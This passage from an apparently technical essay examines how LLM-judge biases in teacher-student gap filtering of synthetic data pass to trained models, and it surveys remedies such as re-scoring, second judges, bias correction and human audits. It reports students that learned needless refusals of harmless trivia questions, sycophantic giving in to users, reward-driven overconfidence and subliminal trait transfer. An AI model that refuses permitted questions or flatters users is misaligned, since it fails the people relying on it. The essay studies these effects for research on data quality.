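| Threshold 3, bonus 0.25 | 12% | 13% |
| Threshold 3, bonus 2 | 24% | 47% |

All of these figures are calculated from assumed numbers. The assumed one-point bonus for moralising may be too large. In tests by Xu and colleagues, cues meant to raise a score raised it by at most about a quarter of a point on average, which corresponds to the fourth row. Nobody seems to have measured the bonus for moralising.

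A student that already moralises changes the calculation only if it does so on the same prompts as the teacher, because the judge's bonuses for the two answers then cancel. If the student that has nearly caught up instead moralises in a random 17% of its answers, the filter tends to drop the teacher's plain answers to those prompts, since only the student gets the bonus there. Moralising answers still make up 27% of the kept set. A loop that repeats the filter may therefore not correct itself as the student learns to moralise.

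### What a student copies

Supervised fine-tuning should roughly reproduce the trait's share. If a share s of the training answers to similar prompts moralise, and the student moralises with probability q, the part of the training loss that depends on q is

−[ s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q) ]

This is lowest at q = s. A student that fits the data well therefore moralises in about 27% of its answers when 27% of the answers in the data moralise. Its rate can fall short of s if training is brief. The rate can also differ from s if the developers run the student so that it always gives its most likely answer, because it would then never moralise on some prompts and always moralise on others.

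Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, similarly tracked how models' stances changed during fine-tuning. They asked models 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's neutrality on immigration by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this happened within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised its support by 0.15 and barely changed its neutrality (0.01). Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. GPT-4o only had to recognise a stance, so its own taste had less room to affect the labels than it would if it were scoring quality. Its labels agreed with two of the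 researchers on 92% of a sample.

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, tested selection itself, with models that are now old. For each prompt they collected several answers, either ten from one model or a few from each of five models. They kept the longest answer, the one with the most varied vocabulary or the least toxic one, and fine-tuned a student on the result. A second student trained on answers picked at random. Each cell gives the student's score before training, after training on random answers, and after training on selected ones:

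| Student and source of answers | Length (tokens) | Lexical diversity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one model | 196 / 184 / 211 | 56 / 63 / 73 | 72 / 68 / 51 |
| Mixtral, one model | 148 / 290 / 313 | 56 / 68 / 79 | 65 / 70 / 43 |
| Llama 2 7B, five models | 196 / 344 / 326 | 56 / 54 / 61 | 72 / 71 / 43 |
| Mixtral, five models | 148 / 303 / 321 | 56 / 56 / 64 | 65 / 73 / 43 |

Selecting for low toxicity worked every time, leaving the student's toxicity 17 to 30 points below that of the student trained on random answers. This is the best direct evidence that a selected attribute passes to a student, and measuring it didn't involve a judge of overall quality. For a trait like length, however, the choice of teacher matters far more than the filter. Mixtral's answers doubled in length even with random selection, and choosing the longest answers added only about 20 tokens.

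The same experiments include a rough analogue of a stricter threshold. With Llama 2 7B, Shimabucoro and colleagues chose the best of 5, 10 or 25 answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers raised the gain in lexical diversity from 8% to 34% and then 42%, but lowered the gain in length from 66% to 47%. A stricter selection can therefore strengthen one trait in the student without strengthening another.

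Traits that nobody selected for also changed, and not always towards the teacher's. When Llama 2 13B was trained on the 7B model's answers to ordinary prompts, its score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. Other students became less biased even though their teachers were more biased than they were. The rule q = s holds only for traits that the training answers display, and most prompts in a general dataset don't bring out a view on disability.

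### When the judge also measures the result

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, came closer to the filter's actual danger, which is training on answers that score well for bad reasons. They took 50 questions whose answers GPT-4o had rated highly. For each, GPT-4o also wrote versions with an added bias, such as padding or an emotional tone, and rewrote them until they scored at least 9 out of 10. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the clean or the biased answers and had two judges score its replies to 92 other questions:

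| Training data | Score from GPT-4o | Score from JudgeLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 clean answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 biased answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 clean | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples and 50 biased | 8.79 | 7.99 |

Training on the biased answers lowered the student's score from GPT-4o by 0.40 points, but did not lower its score from JudgeLM, an open model trained as a judge. Gao and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM gives higher scores to some of the features that the student learned from the biased answers.

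GPT-4o had also selected the training answers, so it would have scored any habit it overrates as an improvement. The researchers didn't report how often the added biases appeared in the student's answers, which would have directly tested whether the student inherited them. So the experiment is weak evidence that biases pass to students, but it shows that the apparent damage depends on which evaluator measures it.

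### Dilution

Mixing the kept set with other data should weaken the tilt. If the developers add n unfiltered teacher answers for each kept one, the trait's share becomes

(s + 0.10n) / (1 + n)

For the student that has nearly caught up with the teacher, adding one unfiltered answer for each kept answer lowers the share of moralising answers from 27% to 18.5%, and adding three lowers it to 14%. Adding more can't lower it below 10%, because the teacher moralises in 10% of its unfiltered answers.

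The table from Gao and colleagues fits this, since the difference between clean and biased special answers disappeared once the 50 special answers made up only about 5% of the training data. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind also found that mixing its synthetic conversations with ordinary training data prevented some strange behaviour, though mainly losses of ability, such as forgetting how to use tools.

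But Yue and Vance's twelve answers came from only 1.6% of their training questions, and the other 98.4% didn't dilute their effect. In a version with no judge, the researchers set the verdicts on the twelve by hand and changed nothing else. Llama refused 31% of unseen questions about the capitals of former states when they rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when they rejected four and 97% when they rejected all of them. About 125 of the remaining training questions also asked for capitals, though not of former states, and the student could still tell the two kinds apart. Dilution presumably works only with examples that show the desired behaviour on the same kind of prompt, so adding mathematics problems would do little to reduce moral reminders in messages to friends.

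### How preference training can go further

DPO does not naturally stop at the trait's share. Suppose the student and teacher each moralise in 10% of their answers, but on unrelated prompts. Before filtering, pairs in which only the teacher moralises are as common as pairs in which only the student does, so the data has no net preference for or against moralising. With a threshold of 3 and the student well behind, 32% of the teacher-only pairs pass the filter, but only 8% of the student-only pairs do. Of the kept pairs in which only one of the two moralises, a proportion w = 0.80 now favour moralising.

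If nothing else distinguished the answers, the DPO loss would be lowest once training had multiplied the odds of moralising by

(w / (1 − w))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common value, this is 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the student would moralise nearly every time. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers from the same kept set would make it moralise 17% of the time. The million isn't a forecast, because real training stops long before this optimum and answers differ in many other ways. But the calculation does explain how the student in Geng and colleagues' toy experiment could end up writing 81 headings after learning that three were better than two.

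The evidence on actual values is mixed. Bhatia and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback changed the stances they measured by at most 0.13 on three topics. They attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers usually differing in style and seldom in stance. They then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, which was rare in the model's answers before DPO, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition.

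Preference training can therefore shift values a lot, but only if the answers in each pair consistently differ in the values they express, which ordinary pairs seem not to do. A gap filter could add some of this contrast by preferring pairs in which only the teacher's answer has the trait that the judge overrates, but whether it would add enough is unknown. Bhatia and colleagues also found that PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that penalises drift from the starting model, hardly changed stances even with the artificial pairs, so the tilt's effect also depends on the training method.

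Reinforcement learning can still overshoot the judge. Yue and Vance made one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, stricter by raising the score an answer needed to earn a reward. The table gives the share of known former-state capitals that the students refused afterwards:

| Answers the judge accepted | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% (default) | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 15% | 88% |
| 35% | 82% | 98% |

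With a stricter cut, the student turned a difference of degree in the judge's doubt into a sharp distinction between categories. Another judge, OLMo-2-13B, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The student trained on its selections refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the doubt, and students still lost 85% to 95% of their answers about former states.

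This experiment comes closest, among those available, to varying a filter's threshold and measuring how a disposition changes. However, the threshold applied to the score of a single answer, and the disposition was refusing to answer trivia.

### Habits that spread beyond the rewarded prompts

The 27% estimate is for prompts like those in the kept set, but a habit may also appear on other prompts. Yue and Vance found that rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight of their runs, since a student can give a long answer to any question.

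OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from a commercial product. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a user selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for this personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

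The habit then reached later models by another route. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, because some of that data came from earlier models' answers. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. A scorer overrated a feature, the model learned it, and the next model was trained on its answers. Developers should worry about this sequence, although no gap filter was involved here. Staff and users noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous, but a slight rise in deference would be harder to find because there is no single word to search for.

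Removing every visible trace of a trait might not be enough either. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small students write lists of numbers or invented syllables, which a judge scored. The judge was the student's own base model, altered to favour a particular animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference shifted detectably towards that animal, compared with a student whose judge favoured another. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. Visible traits are probably a much larger problem with teacher-written answers.

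### Training for character

Many developers now try to instil values deliberately. In character training, they teach a model a set of traits. In constitutional training, they write down principles that define what the model should value. Both methods rely heavily on synthetic data, so the judge's preferences can influence that data at several points, whether or not anyone filters it by the teacher-student gap.

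In Open Character Training, a public pipeline from 2025, a teacher model is given a short constitution and writes the chosen answer to each prompt. The student answers the same prompt without the constitution, which gives the rejected answer. After DPO on these pairs, the student trains on its own reflections and conversations about its character. No judge scores the pairs, so they aren't filtered by gap, but each pair still contains every difference between the teacher and the student, including some that the constitution doesn't cover.

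*Side Effects of Character Training* tested eleven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained through this pipeline on a different constitution, and measured every version against all eleven constitutions. Training raised the intended trait by 156 Elo points on average, which multiplies a model's underlying score by about 2.5. But training on any trait except goodness, even being loving, lowered goodness. The sarcastic version scored 140 points above the original on misalignment, more than the version trained to be misaligned (115). Language models, including the trained ones, judged all of these comparisons. A judge may confuse a sarcastic tone with bad intentions, so the link between sarcasm and misalignment may partly be a judging error too.

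Google DeepMind's team used a longer pipeline to train a list of good traits into Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated situations that called for a trait, answered them with the trait in its instructions, and then rewrote the answers to express it better. An automatic rater scored the responses and removed unrealistic or poor ones, without comparing them to the student's.

In one early attempt, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, so a judge checking them one at a time would have found no errors. But the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?", because too large a share of the dataset showed that behaviour. The tilt in the kept set is a similar problem.

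The team then searched its data for overrepresented patterns and removed the examples containing one of them. Removing answers that opened by validating the user's feelings lowered the trained model's rate of doing this from 26% to 20%, and removing answers that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise lowered that rate from 52% to 41%. Both habits mostly remained, perhaps because the ordinary training data also contained them or the search missed some examples. The score on the team's test of whether the model confirms delusions barely changed, so that test would not have revealed either habit.

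*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used one model, Claude Opus 5, to write advice and stories based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, rewrite the prompts, write new responses and score the results. It filtered by scores for quality and for consistency with the constitution, again without a teacher-student gap. When one model writes, rewrites and scores the text, its preferences shape the text before the filter runs, and the filter is unlikely to remove what those preferences produced.

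As a control, they also used the same pipeline to produce a second set of texts from a handbook about careful work, with no content about values. Small open models trained on this set still refused fewer harmless requests and became easier to trick into fulfilling harmful ones. Subtracting this effect from that of the constitution left much better resistance to manipulation, but also a refusal rate on harmless requests 10 to 18 points higher and somewhat worse coding and tool use. Claude models scored the refusals and the misaligned behaviour, so these measurements came from the same model family as the data. The coding and tool-use results don't depend on Claude's judgments in the same way.

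*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) does include a gap between answers. For each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, the researchers selected 4,000 existing preference pairs in which one answer clearly expressed the value better, and trained separate models on them with DPO. In other experiments, they fine-tuned models on synthetic answers after removing those that didn't express the intended value. The gap concerns a single named value, not overall quality, and the researchers didn't vary its size.

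They then measured how training on one value changed a model's choices on 66 values, with a language model scoring the choices. The wording of the values barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. A developer who knows that a filter favours one trait therefore can't tell from the descriptions of other traits which of them will also change.

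The pipelines differ in what they filter on:

| Training | Source of the answers | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open Character Training | Teacher with a constitution, student without | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with rewriting | Score for realism and quality |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Claude Opus 5, with rewriting | Score for quality and consistency |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Models steered towards one value | Check that the value is present |
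| Liu and colleagues, DPO | Existing preference pairs | Clear gap on one value |

One result suggests that deeper priorities resist this kind of late training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of the models' pretraining documents. They describe no gap filter. The reflections added only 0.55% to the text, yet the models ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas they had not been trained on. The researchers read these rankings from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, so no judge's preferences affected the measurement.

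Models without the early reflections ranked learning and creativity highest, even though they later went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations that expressed the constitution's values. These models had at most 3 billion parameters. If the result holds for larger models, a kept set skewed by the judge's errors might change how often a model moralises without changing what it prioritises in a hard choice. But the stances that Bhatia and colleagues measured changed quickly during fine-tuning, so the answer probably depends on how deep the value is.

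### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Some researchers have varied judged gaps directly, but they measured models' ability rather than their values. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on three sets of 5,000 preference pairs, with gaps of at least 3, exactly 2 and exactly 1. It found that wider gaps made models better at following instructions, as judged by language models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the gap and the quality of the chosen answer separately, and found that quality mattered most.

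No published experiment appears to vary a judged-gap threshold and measure the student's values. The 17% and 27% are therefore calculated from assumptions, and the inference from the kept set to the student relies on experiments that selected data by other criteria. A direct test would train students on sets of equal size, some selected at different thresholds and one selected at random, and count moralising answers in the pool, in each kept set and in each student's replies. People, or at least a model unrelated to the filter's judge, would have to do the counting.

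## Ways to tell a real gap from a judging error

Developers can try to remove the judge's error before the student learns from it. Random error is fairly easy to reduce, but systematic error is harder because most ways of removing it either need people or introduce a new error.

### Scoring the kept examples again

The easiest check is to run the judge again on the kept examples and use only the new scores. In the worked case of a student well behind its teacher, the kept examples had an average judged gap of 4.1 and an average true gap of 2.6. If we again assume that variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.85 points and that the rest of the judge's error repeats, the new gaps would average about 3.6, because the new scores would not repeat the random errors that helped examples pass the threshold. This would reveal 0.5 points of overstatement. The other 1.1 points would remain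 in the new scores, along with any bias towards length.

Only 17% of the pool passed the filter, so scoring those examples again adds about a sixth to the amount of judging. Developers can also drop the examples that fail the second time. But this again favors examples that passed by luck, so getting an unbiased average then requires scoring the remaining examples a third time.

Re-scoring the kept examples is of little use to developers if the judge is very consistent. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) had 25 language models score customer-service conversations from 0 to 1, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave practically the same scores every time, so re-scoring its kept examples would have revealed no overstatement. Yet it gave the higher score to the conversation labelled as better in 78.7% of pairs, and more runs would not have raised that to the 85.1% achieved by Claude Opus 5,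 whose scores varied slightly more.

No published study seems to have re-scored the examples that a teacher-student gap filter kept. The closest evidence is from Hu and Tang, who used 600 separate questions to reveal the same kind of overstatement in self-improvement loops.

### Shrinking gaps by type of prompt

Developers can also correct each judged gap before applying the threshold, by moving it towards the average for similar prompts:

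shrunk gap = m + ρ × (g − m)

Here g is the judged gap, m is the average judged gap for prompts of that type, and ρ is the reliability. With an average of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, a judged gap of 4 shrinks to 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5. If the bell-curve model holds, this is the expected true gap.

As with the corrections from the histogram, shrinking every gap by the same rule leaves their order unchanged, so shrinking helps only when types of prompt differ. Suppose the judge's reliability is 0.8 on coding and 0.5 on advice, and the average gap is 1 for both. Requiring a shrunk gap of 2 then means requiring a judged gap of 2.25 for coding and 3 for advice, so the filter is stricter where the judge is less reliable.

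Finding the reliability for each type is the hard part. If two equally accurate judges make independent errors, the correlation between their judged gaps equals the reliability, because their scores have only the true gap in common. If the judges share a bias, the correlation is higher than the reliability, and the developers shrink the judged gaps too little.

Judges seem to be more accurate on some kinds of assessment than others. On average, the 25 judges in *PADMÉ* agreed with the label on 80% of pairs when scoring friendliness, 68% when scoring whether the agent had solved the customer's problem and 62% when scoring clarity. Average agreement varied little by subject, from 69% to 72% across airlines, banking, retail and telecoms. Grouping prompts by topic may therefore achieve less than grouping them by what the judge has to assess. Part of the difference between assessments comes from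 the labels, though, since people also confirmed fewer of the labels for clarity.

A related idea is to drop scores that contradict those of similar examples. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to match scores across examples with similar text, but lets it leave a set fraction of examples unmatched. These tend to be the ones whose scores conflict with their neighbours'. The paper reports that this produces better reward models than other methods for noisy labels.

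Neither method removes a bias that affects a whole group. If the judge overrates long answers on every request for advice, the group's average is biased too, and a short answer that the judge happened to score fairly looks like the error.

### Asking a second judge

A second judge from another model family can catch errors it doesn't share with the first. Suppose 1,000 examples pass the filter, and the first judge preferred the worse answer in 100 of them. If the second judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the first, it rejects 90 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 good examples. The share of examples with the wrong preference falls from 10% to 1.2%.

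Now suppose that 50 of the 100 mistakes happened because both judges overrate long answers. The second judge accepts all 50, plus about 5 of the others, so the wrong-sign share falls only to 6.4%. Nearly all the remaining mistakes are in favour of long answers. Yue and Vance's panel of five judges also failed because of a shared error.

*PADMÉ* shows how the gain can run out. Chang and colleagues told a customer-service agent to behave well, acceptably or badly in some respect, such as friendliness, and labelled the conversation with the better instructions as the better one. Two judges, which did not see the instructions, then compared the conversations in turn. A pair survived only if both agreed with the label. For 150 pairs, three people also chose the better conversation, and their majority vote served as the standard:

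| Pairs | Number | Labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 (73%) |
| First judge's rejections | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| Second judge's rejections | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Pairs that both judges accepted | 104 | 88 (85%) |

The first judge, a Nemotron model, removed 22 of the 40 wrong labels, along with 14 correct ones. The second, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, removed only 2 of the remaining 18 wrong labels, along with 8 correct ones. In a gap filter, one judge has already approved every kept example, so an added judge is in the same position as gpt-oss-120b was here.

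Ten rejections are too few to draw a conclusion from. The human labels were also unreliable. Any two annotators agreed on only 68% of pairs on average, so some of the 16 surviving "errors" may be the annotators' mistakes. BeeS had more encouraging results, but it combined the size of two scorers' margins instead of getting a second verdict. Money is not much of an obstacle, since generating and filtering all 1,000 pairs in *PADMÉ* with small models cost $23.63.

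### Correcting a known bias

If developers know that the judge overrates length, they can subtract the bonus:

corrected gap = G − bL

As before, L is how much longer the teacher's answer is than the student's, and b is an estimate of β, the points the judge awards for that extra length. Developers can estimate b by padding some answers without adding content and measuring how much the scores rise, which takes a few extra judge calls. Estimating b from ordinary answers is riskier because some long answers deserve their higher scores, so the correction would penalise real quality.

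Removing one bias can strengthen another if the two were partly cancelling each other. Suppose the judge awards 0.75 points for each standard deviation of length and the same for confidence. Longer answers contain more caveats, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. With the student well behind and a threshold of 3, the kept set tilts by 0.24 standard deviations towards each feature. If the developers subtract the length bonus exactly, the tilt towards confidence doubles to 0.48, and the kept set tilts by 0.24 towards shorter answers.

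Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed something similar in training. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model, with and without a penalty for each token:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

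The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the student became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers have less room for hedging, which reward models tend to score as low confidence. The student may also have lost some accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer.

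The effect should be weaker on a gap filter than in reinforcement learning, because a filter can only choose among existing answers, while reinforcement learning lets a model search for whatever the reward overrates. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published length correction in a setting closer to filtering, where five reward models picked the best of several answers. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within single prompts from AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

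They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because the outcome depends on the model that developers later train. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) in the trained model's own answers.

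### Capping the gap

Excluding examples whose judged gap is above a set limit removes many of the judge's large errors. Noise-tolerant boosting similarly stops trying to fit extreme examples, and the μ − 2σ rule avoids the lowest-scoring answers.

The harm from capping judged gaps depends on how far the student is behind the teacher. If it is well behind, a cap of 6 removes about 5% of the examples that passed a threshold of 3. The removed examples have an average true gap of 3.9, compared with 2.6 for all the examples that passed, so the cap discards the student's worst failures, such as dangerous advice about medicines.

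If the student has nearly caught up with the teacher and the judge makes gross errors on 2% of prompts, the same cap removes 6% of the kept set. The removed examples have an average true gap of only 0.3, and the teacher's answer is worse in 27% of them. But the share of the kept set where the teacher's answer is worse falls by less than one percentage point, because most such examples have judged gaps between 3 and 6.

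Reading the extreme examples may be better than discarding them, since only about 90 out of 10,000 prompts would exceed the cap in the first case and 26 in the second.

Geng and colleagues provide some evidence that very wide gaps are unnecessary. They built 21 preference datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on each. Benchmark results improved as the average judged gap rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Because results did not fall at wider gaps, this suggests that capping the gap would do little harm, but not that it would help. The gaps were also averaged over whole datasets, which may hide the effect of extreme pairs.

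### Making pairs without a judge

Geng and colleagues' main proposal, the *delta learning hypothesis*, is that DPO can improve a student as long as the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones, even if both are worse than the student's own. Model size can then replace the judge, with the larger of two related models writing every chosen answer.

They tested this by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0.

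A second comparison isolates the judge's contribution. Geng and colleagues kept the same pairs of answers but had GPT-4o decide which answer in each was better. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them. The two students were about equally good overall:

| Source of labels | Average of 11 benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 63.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 62.4 |

The student trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Only the labels differed, so this is unusually direct evidence that a judge's choices can lengthen a student's answers. Geng and colleagues attribute the extra length to the judge's length bias. But the same labels improved the score on TruthfulQA, so some of the judge's disagreements with the size rule were probably useful.

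Released models now use the method. *Olmo 3* reports that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model worse. When the developers instead used Qwen3 32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, the 7-billion-parameter version's average on a set of benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 72.7. For the version without long reasoning, they combined such pairs with judged ones and reported that the gains were complementary.

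The size rule replaces the judge's biases with the differences between two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how well a single feature predicts which answer is the chosen one:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the larger and the smaller model show the feature. If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, headings alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. The same experiments found no average gain from single-pair data for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which gained 4.8 points from judged data. This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, and the students and training settings differed too much to say why. Drawing answers from nine models improved on single pairs for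 three of four students, but still fell short of judged data.

The differences can include values. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on the judge-free pairs alone gave 35%, while the judged pairs alone produced less than half the full increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Reversing the labels lowered the student's rate to 0.6%.

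No individual pair looked sycophantic. A language model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't reduce it.

When developers use a teacher-student gap filter to make preference pairs, the teacher writes nearly all the chosen answers and the student writes nearly all the rejected ones. If the teacher is more sycophantic than the student, the student might learn sycophancy even with a perfect judge. Supervised fine-tuning looks safer here, since training on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

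### An audit by band

None of these remedies measures how much error remains. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of ways to clean preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct and calls for datasets in which people have verified some of the labels. Developers can create such a dataset for their own filter by having people score a sample.

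They would divide the whole pool into bands by judged gap, including the examples that the filter rejected, and draw a random sample from each. Annotators score both answers by the developers' written standard. They don't see the judge's scores or know which model wrote which answer, and the order of the answers is random. The results for the kept examples might look like this, with invented numbers:

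| Judged gap | Share of kept set | Average judged gap | Average gap from people | Overstatement | Teacher's answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 60% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5% |
| 4 to 6 | 30% | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4% |
| Over 6 | 10% | 7.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 15% |

Weighting the bands by their shares gives an overstatement of 1.9 points and a wrong-sign share of 5.7% for the kept set. With ordinary random error, overstatement grows steadily as the gap widens and wrong signs become rarer, as in the first two rows. Both columns jump when the gap exceeds 6, which suggests gross errors, so these developers have a reason to cap the gap or read the examples with the widest gaps.

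To measure the tilt, annotators compare how often a feature, such as moral reminders, appears in the kept teacher answers and in a random sample of all the teacher's answers. Developers can also estimate β, how strongly the judge rewards length, by plotting the judge's error (the judged gap minus the people's gap) against L and taking the slope. The estimate needs both kept and rejected examples, weighted by each band's share of the pool, because the slope comes out too small within a narrow band of judged gaps.

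The number of examples depends on the question. For overstatement, the sample size per band is

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)²

In the worked case, true gaps at a given judged gap have a standard deviation of 1.06 points. If annotators add random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the combined standard deviation is √(1.06² + 1.5²) = 1.84 points. Estimating the overstatement to within 0.3 points with 95% confidence then takes about 145 examples.

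The wrong-sign share is more expensive to estimate, because annotators' random errors cancel out of an average but not out of a count. In *PADMÉ*, the 68% agreement between annotators would mean that one annotator is wrong about 20% of the time and a majority of three about 11%, if their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. If w is the real wrong-sign share and e is the panel's error rate, the panel will report

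w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

When w is 5% and e is 11%, this comes to 15%, three times the real figure. Developers can solve the equation for w, but this correction also magnifies the sampling error. Estimating a 5% share to within 3 points would take about 200 examples with perfect annotators, but takes about 890 with this panel. Annotators should make fewer mistakes where true gaps are wide, so fewer examples may be enough.

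If moralising rises from 10% of the teacher's answers to 17% of the kept ones, as in the earlier calculation, about 370 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the tilt.

Chang and colleagues paid about 67 cents per judgement. At that rate, three judgements on each of 890 examples would cost about $1,800 per band. Their annotators were colleagues, though, and outside experts would charge more.

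Developers should have the same people score the student's own answers before and after training. An audit of the Olmo 3 preference pairs for agreement with users would probably have found nothing wrong. The sycophancy appeared only when researchers questioned the trained model and then objected to its answers.
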